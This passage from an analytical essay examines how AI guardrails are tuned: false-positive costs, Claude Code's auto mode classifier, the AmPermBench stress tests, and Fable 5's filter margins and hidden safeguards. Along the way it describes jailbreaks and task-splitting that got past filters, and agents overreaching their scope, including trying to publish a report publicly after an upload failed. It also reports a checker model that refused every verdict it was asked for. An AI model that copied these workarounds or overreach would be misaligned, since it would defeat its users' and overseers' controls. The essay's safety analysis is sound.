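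Figures from coding agents give at most one rough point on the curve. Manual approval would have interrupted about 7% of harmless actions in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, and about a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. If we pretend that these figures describe the same product and that false alarms caused all the bypassing, *a* is about 4, and the best false positive rate for the invented classifier is about 2.8%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives some support to the second assumption, reporting that some users chose automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

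But suppose that the same quarter of sessions would have used bypass mode anyway, for instance to let agents run overnight. Then *k* would be 75% at every false positive rate, and a more lenient threshold would catch less harm without bringing anyone back. Both curves pass through the same point but lead to opposite advice, so a company that tests different thresholds on randomly chosen users should try at least three, and follow users for long enough to see who gives up on the guardrail.

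### Adding the cost of false blocks

Effective protection leaves out the time that users lose to false blocks. Adding it gives an expected cost per action of

*bM*[1 − *k*(*f*)*t*(*f*)] + (1 − *b*)*C* × *k*(*f*) × *f*

The first part is the damage from harmful actions that get through, and the second is the time lost by users who still have the guardrail on. The table again uses a base rate of one in 1,000 and a cost of $2 per false positive, with *a* equal to 10.

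| | Miss costs $500 | Miss costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate under the standard rule | 2.5% | 11.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 actions at that rate | $207 | $3,564 |
| Best false positive rate when users can leave | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Cost per 1,000 actions at that rate | $179 | $1,595 |

Ignoring the users who leave raises the total cost by only about 16% when a miss costs $500, but more than doubles it when a miss costs $5,000. In the second case, the standard rule gives a false positive rate of 11.6%, which leaves more than two thirds of activity unguarded. The best rate barely changes between the two columns. However costly the harm, the best rate never exceeds 1.4%, where effective protection peaks, because beyond that point a stricter gate stops less harm and wastes more time per action it checks. Costly harm is therefore a good reason to make a gate strict only if its users will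 tolerate it.

### Users with different tolerance and different risks

When users differ in patience, a single threshold can suit none of them. Suppose half of all harmful actions come from the agents of patient users (*a* = 1) and half from those of impatient users (*a* = 100). The best single false positive rate is about 0.5%, which gives an effective protection of 53%. Giving each group its own best threshold would raise the average to 66%.

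The best single threshold can also change abruptly. If patient users account for 90% of the harmful actions, the best false-positive rate is about 7%, and nearly all the impatient users turn the gate off. This is optimal in the model because those users contribute little of the harm. A company might reasonably reject that threshold, since it leaves the impatient users with almost no protection.

Safety depends on the share of harmful actions that the guardrail still checks, which may differ from the share of all activity it checks. In the simple model, whether users leave depends on the false positive rate. If it depends on precision instead, as in Roulston and Smith's model of compliance, users with the fewest harmful actions will leave first, because nearly all the blocks they see are wrong. Losing them would reduce safety less than the drop in guarded activity suggests.

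The opposite could also happen. The heavy users who have the most reason to use bypass mode may also run the agents most likely to do serious damage. Nobody has compared the rates of harmful actions among people who keep a gate on and otherwise similar people who turn it off.

Users may disagree about which blocks are false positives. Turan had an LLM play three reviewers and label the 125 actions. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. If two real developers differed this much, they would report very different false positive rates for the same gate.

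### When the user is the threat

The model of effective protection suits an action gate because the gate's user wants to avoid the harm. Someone who wants to do harm will switch off an optional filter however accurate it is, so *k* is zero for that person at every threshold. Making the filter stricter adds no protection against them and drives away honest users. An optional filter's threshold should therefore depend only on accidents and on attacks the user did not intend, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

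A mandatory answer filter still catches as many attacks when honest users leave, but their departure is a cost. Let *h* be the chance that a false block makes an honest user leave and *V* the value lost if they do. Let *s* be the share of blocked attackers who do the same damage with another tool. The standard rule then becomes

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*C* + *hV*) / ((1 − *s*)*M*)

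In the earlier case, one request in a million was harmful, each harmful request caused $100 million of damage, and the standard rule blocked 42% of harmless requests. If one false block in 100 loses a user worth $1,000, a false positive costs $12 instead of $2, and the best false positive rate falls to 21%. If four out of five attackers can also do the same damage elsewhere, it falls to 9%. Losing users therefore makes the best filter more lenient. Unlike an optional gate, though, the filter has no peak beyond which making it stricter catches fewer attacks.

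Even a 9% false positive rate would be intolerable for most products. A better classifier would help far more than a different threshold. If the average scores of harmful and harmless requests were five standard deviations apart instead of three, and the two kinds of error were weighed the same way, the best threshold would give a false positive rate of 0.8% and catch 99.5% of harmful requests.

A stricter filter may not catch more attacks. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares how models handle biological research prompts, describes a policy change that increased refusals of harmless prompts without improving detection of those with both peaceful and harmful uses. Such a change makes the filter worse however the provider weighs false positives against missed attacks, even if no user leaves.

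Losing users can also mislead a provider that keeps recalculating its threshold. If half the honest users leave and all the attackers stay, the base rate of attacks roughly doubles, and under the standard rule the provider should block on half as much evidence. The stricter filter then drives away more honest users, although the number of attackers has not changed. Kireyev's data suggest that those who stay may be unusual. In one group of GPT-3.5-turbo users, 78% of the messages written after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

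The catch rate in these calculations should also count only the harm that the filter prevents. If the model would have refused a harmful request anyway, blocking it first prevents no further harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, each in several wordings, with thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. For every monitor, the share caught was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large among requests the model refused as among those it answered.

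When harmful requests used the wording that the model answered most often, the filter Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of them, but only 4% of those the model answered. A provider that used the 15% figure would overestimate the filter's benefit nearly fourfold. Even at a stricter setting, with a false positive rate of 10%, the text guards caught requests the model refused 1.7 times as often, on average, as requests it answered. They also missed more than a third of the requests that the model answered only in a softer wording.

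Karne's main results come from one open-weight model and benchmark requests, so the ratios will differ in other products. But any provider can make the same measurement by running its model without the filter on harmful requests and checking which answers the filter would have stopped. The share of attackers who would succeed elsewhere is much harder to measure.

### Letting users set the threshold

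If users differ so much, a company could let each of them choose a threshold, but the experiments on this are not encouraging. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) had 72 engineering students run a simulated factory in which a red or green signal marked each product as faulty or sound. The students chose the threshold for the red signal and could change it after every ten products. They knew how common faults were and how many points they lost for each kind of error.

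Students moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. When false alarms became worse than misses, the best threshold rose by about 1.7, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, but students raised theirs by less than 0.5. A second experiment with 57 students had similar results.

Some students also saw how often the red and green signals would be correct at each setting. These students scored best and adjusted almost perfectly to changes in the fault rate, but still gave too little weight to costs. Their answers suggested a simple strategy of keeping one kind of accuracy near 95% and the other above about 80%.

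That strategy would fail badly when harm is rare. Botzer and colleagues predict that users who see an alarm's precision would then set an extremely high threshold and detect very few faults. With this section's invented classifier and one harmful action in 1,000, a developer who required 80% of blocks to be correct would catch only about 18% of harmful actions. Botzer and colleagues did not test faults that rare, and people might change their strategy. The researchers recommend that designers calculate thresholds and set them automatically where possible.

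An earlier experiment they describe was more favourable to user control. People who adjusted their own warning threshold did nearly as well as people with an automatic one, although about 30% of their adjustments went in the wrong direction.

Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users struggle to set thresholds because the right setting is hard to work out, especially when people react strongly to false positives, and because the information needed to find it is hard to collect. A developer's own experience would be a poor guide. Suppose an agent sends 60 actions an hour to a gate that wrongly blocks 1.1% of harmless actions and catches 76% of harmful ones, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. In a 40-hour week, the developer would see about 25 false blocks and two correct ones, and the gate would miss a harmful action about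 once every two weeks. In most weeks the developer would see many false blocks and no missed harmful actions, which would favor making the gate more lenient.

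## Making each false positive cheaper for the user

A threshold controls how often a guardrail wrongly blocks people, but users also care how much trouble each wrong block causes. Their burden is roughly

time lost per hour = false blocks per hour × time lost to each

Suppose an agent sends 60 harmless actions an hour to a guardrail that wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. If each block takes the developer five minutes to resolve, they lose a little over a minute an hour. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 4% wastes the same amount of time if each block takes 30 seconds to resolve. A designer can therefore reduce the burden without moving the threshold, by making each false positive quicker to resolve or by sending the guardrail fewer harmless items.

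Reducing the time users lose to each block could also improve safety. In the previous section's model, effective protection peaked at 69% when *a* was 10. If users leave because of the time they lose, cutting the time lost per block to a tenth has the same effect as lowering *a* to 1. Effective protection would then rise to 78% at the same threshold, and to 87% if the company also chose the best new threshold. Nobody has tested whether guardrail users behave like this. But the students studied by Manzey and colleagues ignored far more alarms once a third task left them less time to check, which suggests that the burden of responding matters.

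### How auto mode decides

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. An action can go through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code allows tools on a fixed list that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. It also allows actions covered by the user's own narrow rules.
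2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier's quick first check.
4. A slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged.

The first two steps reduce false positives by keeping harmless actions away from the classifier. Other tools do something similar. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents edit freely inside the user's workflow and data folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. OpenAI advises Codex users who see too many reviews of routine actions to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder or a narrow rule for a test command.

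The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 default rules, including rules against destroying data, weakening security and running code from outside repositories. They also list exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorised unless the user asked for it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission.

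Anthropic tested the quick check by itself and then both checks together:

| | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false positives but misses about 11% of the overreaching actions that the quick check would have caught. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the slower check prevents about 780 false blocks for each extra harmful action it lets through. If a false block costs $2, the slower check is worth using as long as a missed harmful action costs less than about $1,560 on average. If a false block costs only 10 cents, that limit falls to $78. Reducing the cost of each false positive is therefore also a reason to make the gate stricter.

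### What happens after a block

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company introduced auto mode so that people could start a large task and walk away. They couldn't do that if every block stopped the work, so the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the restriction. Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to a single retry.

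OpenAI's Auto-review also returns its reasons to the agent. The Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues contains seven denials. The agent found another way after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

An agent is much more likely to finish a long run if it can recover from false blocks. Suppose it sends a gate 60 harmless actions an hour for eight hours, and the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, independently. If every false block stops the work, the agent has about a 15% chance of finishing. The chance rises to 44% if it recovers from four out of seven blocks, as in the Codex snapshot, and to 83% if it recovers from nine out of ten. Seven denials are too few to give a reliable recovery rate, and some of them were presumably correct.

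Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic brings in a human at that point because an agent that is blocked repeatedly may be following an attacker's instructions or trying to do something the user does not want. If the agent is running in a script with nobody there to ask, Claude Code ends the process. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

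If errors were independent, they would almost never trigger these limits during harmless work. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20 false blocks, and the chance of three particular actions all being blocked is about one in 16 million. With the quick check alone, 20 false blocks would take only about 235 actions. But errors tend to repeat. If each retry after a false block has a 50% chance of being blocked too, a quarter of false blocks will lead to three in a row and bring back the human.

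A retry can also be more dangerous than the original action. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. The upload hadn't failed because of a false block, but a false block could lead an agent to look for a workaround in the same way, so the gate has to check workarounds too.

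### Giving the classifier more context

Some blocks follow a sensible rule but make no sense in the circumstances. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* calls such alarms "nuisance alarms" and attributes them to insensitivity to context. For example, the command `git reset --hard` can destroy a developer's unsaved work, but blocking it every time would annoy people who have little or nothing to lose. Anthropic now gives the classifier the project's current status before such a command runs. The classifier also receives a code repository's status as public or private before the agent sends anything there.

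Anthropic made some of these changes after a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic did not publish a new false positive rate with these results, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more overall, whether harmful or not.

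Anthropic's classifier did worse on the test of overreaching actions when it could also read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools. A version that was given only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), but the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. Both rates also depend on how many sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged. Suppose 24 harmful sessions occurred in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions but only 381 manual ones. The rates would then be 2.4% and 6.3%, although auto mode had prevented no harm. The result is encouraging, but it cannot show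 how much safer auto mode is for a typical user.

### The AmPermBench stress test

The stress test that BestHub summarised, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks from their AmPermBench test. In each task, the user's aim is clear but the request is vague about what the agent may change, how much damage it could do or how risky the work is. The agent made 253 changes, and the researchers judged each against a reference answer.

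| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests of real actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions that reached the classifier | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all changes | 19.8% | 81.0% |

Ji and colleagues say the gap reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's results. AmPermBench contains only requests that are hard to interpret, whereas Anthropic measured its false positive rate on everyday actions, most of which were probably easy to judge.

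Part of the gap arises because auto mode's classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up about 37% of the changes. Based on the published rates, these edits included about 51 of the 142 unauthorised changes, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of them. The problem was worst in tasks that involved deleting old files and records, where auto mode missed 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Leaving these edits unchecked spares users many interruptions, but it relies on dangerous actions going through the shell.

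Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the classifier had enough information to decide correctly. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they ran the same tasks on newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents' permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the reference answer allowed it to delete only that user's own files, a limit the request never mentioned.

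Missing rules are only a partial excuse, because a careful checker could have blocked many of these actions, or asked the user, without knowing the hidden rule. Anthropic's own standard is that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic lists a similar case among the actions auto mode should block, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job they mean.

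Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three products, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance. Moving a threshold cannot reduce both. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Claude Code's checker ran three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions and missed 10, 13 and 16 of them. The added sentences also came from the reference answers, so they were always complete and correct, and ordinary users would write worse ones.

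Adding a sentence that states the rules to every request might take a user more time than it saves by preventing false blocks. In the original runs, Claude Code wrongly blocked 19 actions over 128 tasks, or about one for every seven tasks. But when the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94%. If a rule applies to many tasks, a team can save effort by writing it once in its settings.

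Switching to a stronger model did not have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, the new checker missed one out-of-scope action instead of ten, but it refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the slower check. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Blocking whenever the checker fails can make a gate look safer in a test while making it much more annoying to use. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

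### Fallback, notices and billing

An answer filter cannot let the user approve a blocked request, but falling back to a weaker model can make the block less disruptive. For blocked Fable 5 requests, Anthropic currently falls back to Opus 5 in biology and chemistry and to Opus 4.8 in offensive security. Fable 5's scores on graduate-level science with and without fallback showed that this can save much of the user's work.

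The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Someone who overlooks the notice after a false positive in their third message could get weaker answers for the rest of a long conversation. Even after the user switches back, the original request may set off the filter again because it is still in the conversation.

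Developers who use Anthropic's models through its API have to turn on fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without it, a refusal arrives as a successful response that may contain no text. A program that doesn't check for refusals could then show its users a blank answer. With fallback on, Anthropic records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model. This avoids repeated refusals but may also keep harmless follow-up questions from reaching the better model.

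Some users also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks:

| When the filter stops the request | Charge |
|---|---|
| Before any answer, for cybersecurity or general harms | None |
| Before any answer, for biology, frontier LLM work or extracting the model's reasoning | Normal rate |
| Partway through an answer | Normal rate for the request and the text produced so far |

If a weaker model then answers, its answer costs extra. Anthropic usually gives a credit so that the customer does not pay twice to cache the conversation.

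Anthropic says it charges for some refusals, but only in categories where it finds few false positives. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) costs less than half a cent. An attacker who tries a million variations of that request would pay about $4,000. A refused request that includes 100,000 tokens of files could cost up to about $1.

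The policy is harder on honest biologists than Anthropic's false positive figures suggest. Biology may produce few false positives overall because few customers work in it. Anthropic's count also excludes harmless questions that it blocks on purpose as a safety margin, so a toxicologist can be charged for a refusal that isn't counted as a false positive. Charging only for repeated refusals from the same account would still deter mass probing but spare most people whose harmless questions are occasionally refused.

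Providers can also hide a block, but this makes a false positive worse for the user. When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building frontier LLMs, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company gave up the secrecy a day later, after AI researchers and developers protested. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with "very few false positives", while people can probe visible ones for weaknesses. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible fallback.

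An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters. For honest users, somewhat more visible blocks are probably still better than hidden ones. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request or change models in a minute, but someone who gets a secretly weakened answer could spend days building on it. Hidden blocks also give people a reason to doubt answers that no filter has changed.

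### Graded warnings

Designers of workplace alarms usually set very low thresholds to avoid missing anything, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. An ordinary alarm then sounds the same for a slight irregularity as for an obvious emergency. A likelihood alarm has several levels that show the operator how probable the danger is.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. People did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signs of a problem, and received graded alerts as colours or spoken phrases. The alerts helped people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

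*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary one. People trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied with it more and did better at both the alarm task and their other task. Being able to check the underlying data worsened performance on the other task only for people with the ordinary alarm. Those with the likelihood alarm probably saved time by checking mainly the doubtful cases.

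The previous section's invented classifier shows how much a second level could help. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier flags 2.5% of harmless actions, it will flag 2,585 out of 100,100 actions, and only 3.3% of those will be harmful. A second, higher threshold would divide them like this:

| Warning | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
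| Strong | 100 | 46 | 32% |
| Weak | 2,400 | 39 | 1.6% |

A company could stop the agent for strong warnings and send weak ones to a slower automatic check. The developer would then face 146 interruptions instead of 2,585, plus any that the slower check passed on. But if nobody acted on the weak warnings, 39 more harmful actions would go through. People who saw both levels might also learn to ignore the weak ones, which would be reasonable for minor risks but not for risks to a production database.

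Some guard models already have a middle category, such as Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label, which sits between safe and unsafe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests ways of approving agents' commands, used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which blocks both controversial and unsafe items. Blocking both loses the benefit of the middle category, which reduces the user's burden only if it leads to something less disruptive than a block, such as a second check or a request for confirmation.

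OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company lets its own agents visit expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This limits interruptions to unfamiliar sites, where a reviewer might know something the fixed rules don't cover.

Auto mode also uses warnings in some places where a block would be too disruptive. If a web page or file seems to contain an attacker's instructions, Claude Code passes it to the agent with a warning to treat it as suspicious. If a helper agent's work looks suspicious when it finishes, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning. A false positive then disrupts little, because the work continues. However, a correct warning protects the user only if the agent heeds it, so Anthropic relies on the classifier to catch any dangerous action that follows. For the most serious risks, such as sending secrets outside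 the company, the classifier should never approve the action, and a user who wants it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Codex's reviewer rates each action on how clearly the user authorised it and how much damage it could do. When Yang and colleagues stated the rules explicitly, the reviewer gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that they were small or easy to undo. Allowing minor overreach can prevent many annoying blocks, but because the reviewer had already given these 16 actions a low authorisation rating, asking the user would often have been better than approving them.

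## Who sets the threshold and who may switch the guardrail off

Anthropic alone sets the threshold for Fable 5's answer filter. With an action gate, the company that makes the coding agent chooses the default mode, but an employer can choose a different one, and a developer can often switch out of either.

### The safety margin in Fable 5

Anthropic sorts security work into four classes and treats each differently on Fable 5.

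| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
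| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

"Dual-use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, asks for the same things as a criminal. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and what authorisation they have.

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk class and some of the benign class. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By this list, Hugging Face's analysis of its attacker's log and the engineer's one-line security fix were both benign work. Anthropic expected the margin to cause some mistakes like these and accepted them.

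One reason for the margin is to resist jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter's boundary, so if the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, they unlock only harmless work. For example, suppose a jailbreak lowers the scores that the invented classifier from the threshold section gives to harmful requests by one standard deviation.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
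|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 2% | 16% |
| Harmful requests caught, no jailbreak | 84% | 98% |
| Harmful requests caught, with the jailbreak | 50% | 84% |

The wide margin fully offsets the jailbreak, but it blocks seven times as many harmless requests. It would help much less against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. If a jailbreak made harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones, the wide margin would catch only 16% of them.

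Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the breach had reached only the model's safety margin, which would make it harmless. The US government was not convinced and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

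Anthropic's other reason for the margin was to release Fable 5 sooner. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and says that waiting for a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months. This is a good argument for a temporary margin. Even biologists lost little, because a delay would have left them using an older model anyway. But the argument weakens the longer the margin lasts, and a bad start may have lasting effects, as Coverity's makers found.

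### How Anthropic retuned the filter

Anthropic changed Fable's filters four times between the June launch and November 2026. It usually said more about the effect on harmless work than about how many harmful requests the filters caught.

| Change | Effect on users | What Anthropic reported about harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| June: launch | Filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions | Attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time in an automated test |
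| July: stricter security classifier | More flags on routine coding, with no figure | Blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| August: new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" triggered, with no figure |
| September: Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer security false positives | Caught essentially every harmful example in a security test |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | As robust as Fable 5.1 |

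Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with the July classifier. The 99% figure covers only the technique in that report, so it is not a general catch rate. Since much weaker models could do the same work, blocking it probably prevented little harm. The larger benefit may have been that Fable 5 could return, as the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. People could then ask about lab results or school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5. An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a better classifier, a smaller margin or both, and outsiders cannot tell how much the change weakened protection without knowing the catch rate.

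The September figure is harder still to interpret, because Anthropic also changed what it intended to block. *Made with Fable 5.1* says the 60% reduction came partly from letting people use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that this applies only to source code. The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. The September filter therefore allowed some requests that Anthropic had intended to block in August, even if the classifier scored them the same.

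Fable 5.1's filter has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal signals during every exchange and sends any exchange that looks related to security to a separate LLM for examination. Anthropic combines the two results to decide whether to block. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic kept a wide margin, and the filter still blocked more harmless defensive coding than the one on Opus 5.

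The September system card did report a catch rate. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful requests, meaning they left no room for improvement on it. Such a test can show that a filter has no obvious gaps, but it is a poor way to compare two good filters. A filter that caught all 300 examples in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%, and attackers look for the requests that a test leaves out.

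Anthropic therefore also tested the filter against attackers who adapt. An automated attacker could send 400 messages per session and go back to try again after each block, and Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get working exploits and never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the task into requests that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. To stop this method with a stricter threshold, the filter would have to block ordinary fixes and explanations too.

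*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing, November's Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer security blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If nearly all blocks fell into those two categories, an overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned security. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and penetration testing.

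Together, the September and November reductions would bring security blocks down to about 16% of their earlier level, and the August and November reductions would bring biology blocks down to about 9%. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and mixes of users. Still, the June complaints about Fable 5 are probably a poor guide to Fable 5.2.

To show that a filter has improved, a provider should run the old and new versions on the same requests, with the same definition of harm, and publish both error rates. It could keep some of the harmful examples secret so that attackers cannot learn from them.

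### Hidden safeguards and the cost of being visible

Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that weakened some answers about building frontier LLMs until users protested in June 2026. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals, according to the original description quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because people can probe visible ones, "so they have to be robust", as Willison quotes it. An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt failed and can change the wording and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker with 400 tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a filter that missed only about one wording in 7,800. A provider might need a wide safety margin to achieve such a low miss rate.

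If a safeguard is hidden, an attacker may not know whether an answer is genuine. But someone with working test code or access to another model can often spot a bad answer.

Anthropic estimated that the affected 0.03% of traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 1% of all traffic, about 3% of their requests would have been affected. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Neither objected mainly to the number of false positives.

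### Different thresholds for verified users

A provider can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program for security work and its Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can now apply through either programme for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar scheme.

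The case for these schemes is that checking the person supplies information that the request lacks. In the earlier example, one request in a million was harmful and the best filter blocked 42% of harmless requests. If harmful requests were 100 times rarer among verified users, the same calculation would give a false positive rate of about 4%. The filter would catch a smaller share of harmful requests (90% instead of 99.7%), but verified users would send far fewer of them. This depends on the checks working. Criminals have a strong reason to apply for verification or steal a verified account, so harmful requests may be more common in the group than the provider hopes.

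Verification has false positives too, since a provider may turn away an honest applicant. It also takes time and identity documents, as the engineer with the one-line fix complained. A full-time security researcher might recover that time within weeks, but someone who is blocked once a month would probably not bother to apply. Security teams should apply before an emergency, as the Hugging Face case showed. Providers can also exclude people by location, as Anthropic did in September when it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations.

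The engineer also objected to data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says Anthropic wanted to keep customer data for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. Forrester adds that a White House order on sharing new models with the government also contains a 30-day period, which it says puts safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". The order covers models, not customers' prompts, so the connection looks weak, but a company with confidential code may not want to rely on that distinction.

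Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. It stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and by default the customer does any human review. Eligible companies can use Fable 5.1 without data retention until the system is ready. These arrangements meet much of the objection for a large company, but an engineer working alone may not qualify and would still have to hand over identity documents to get looser filters.

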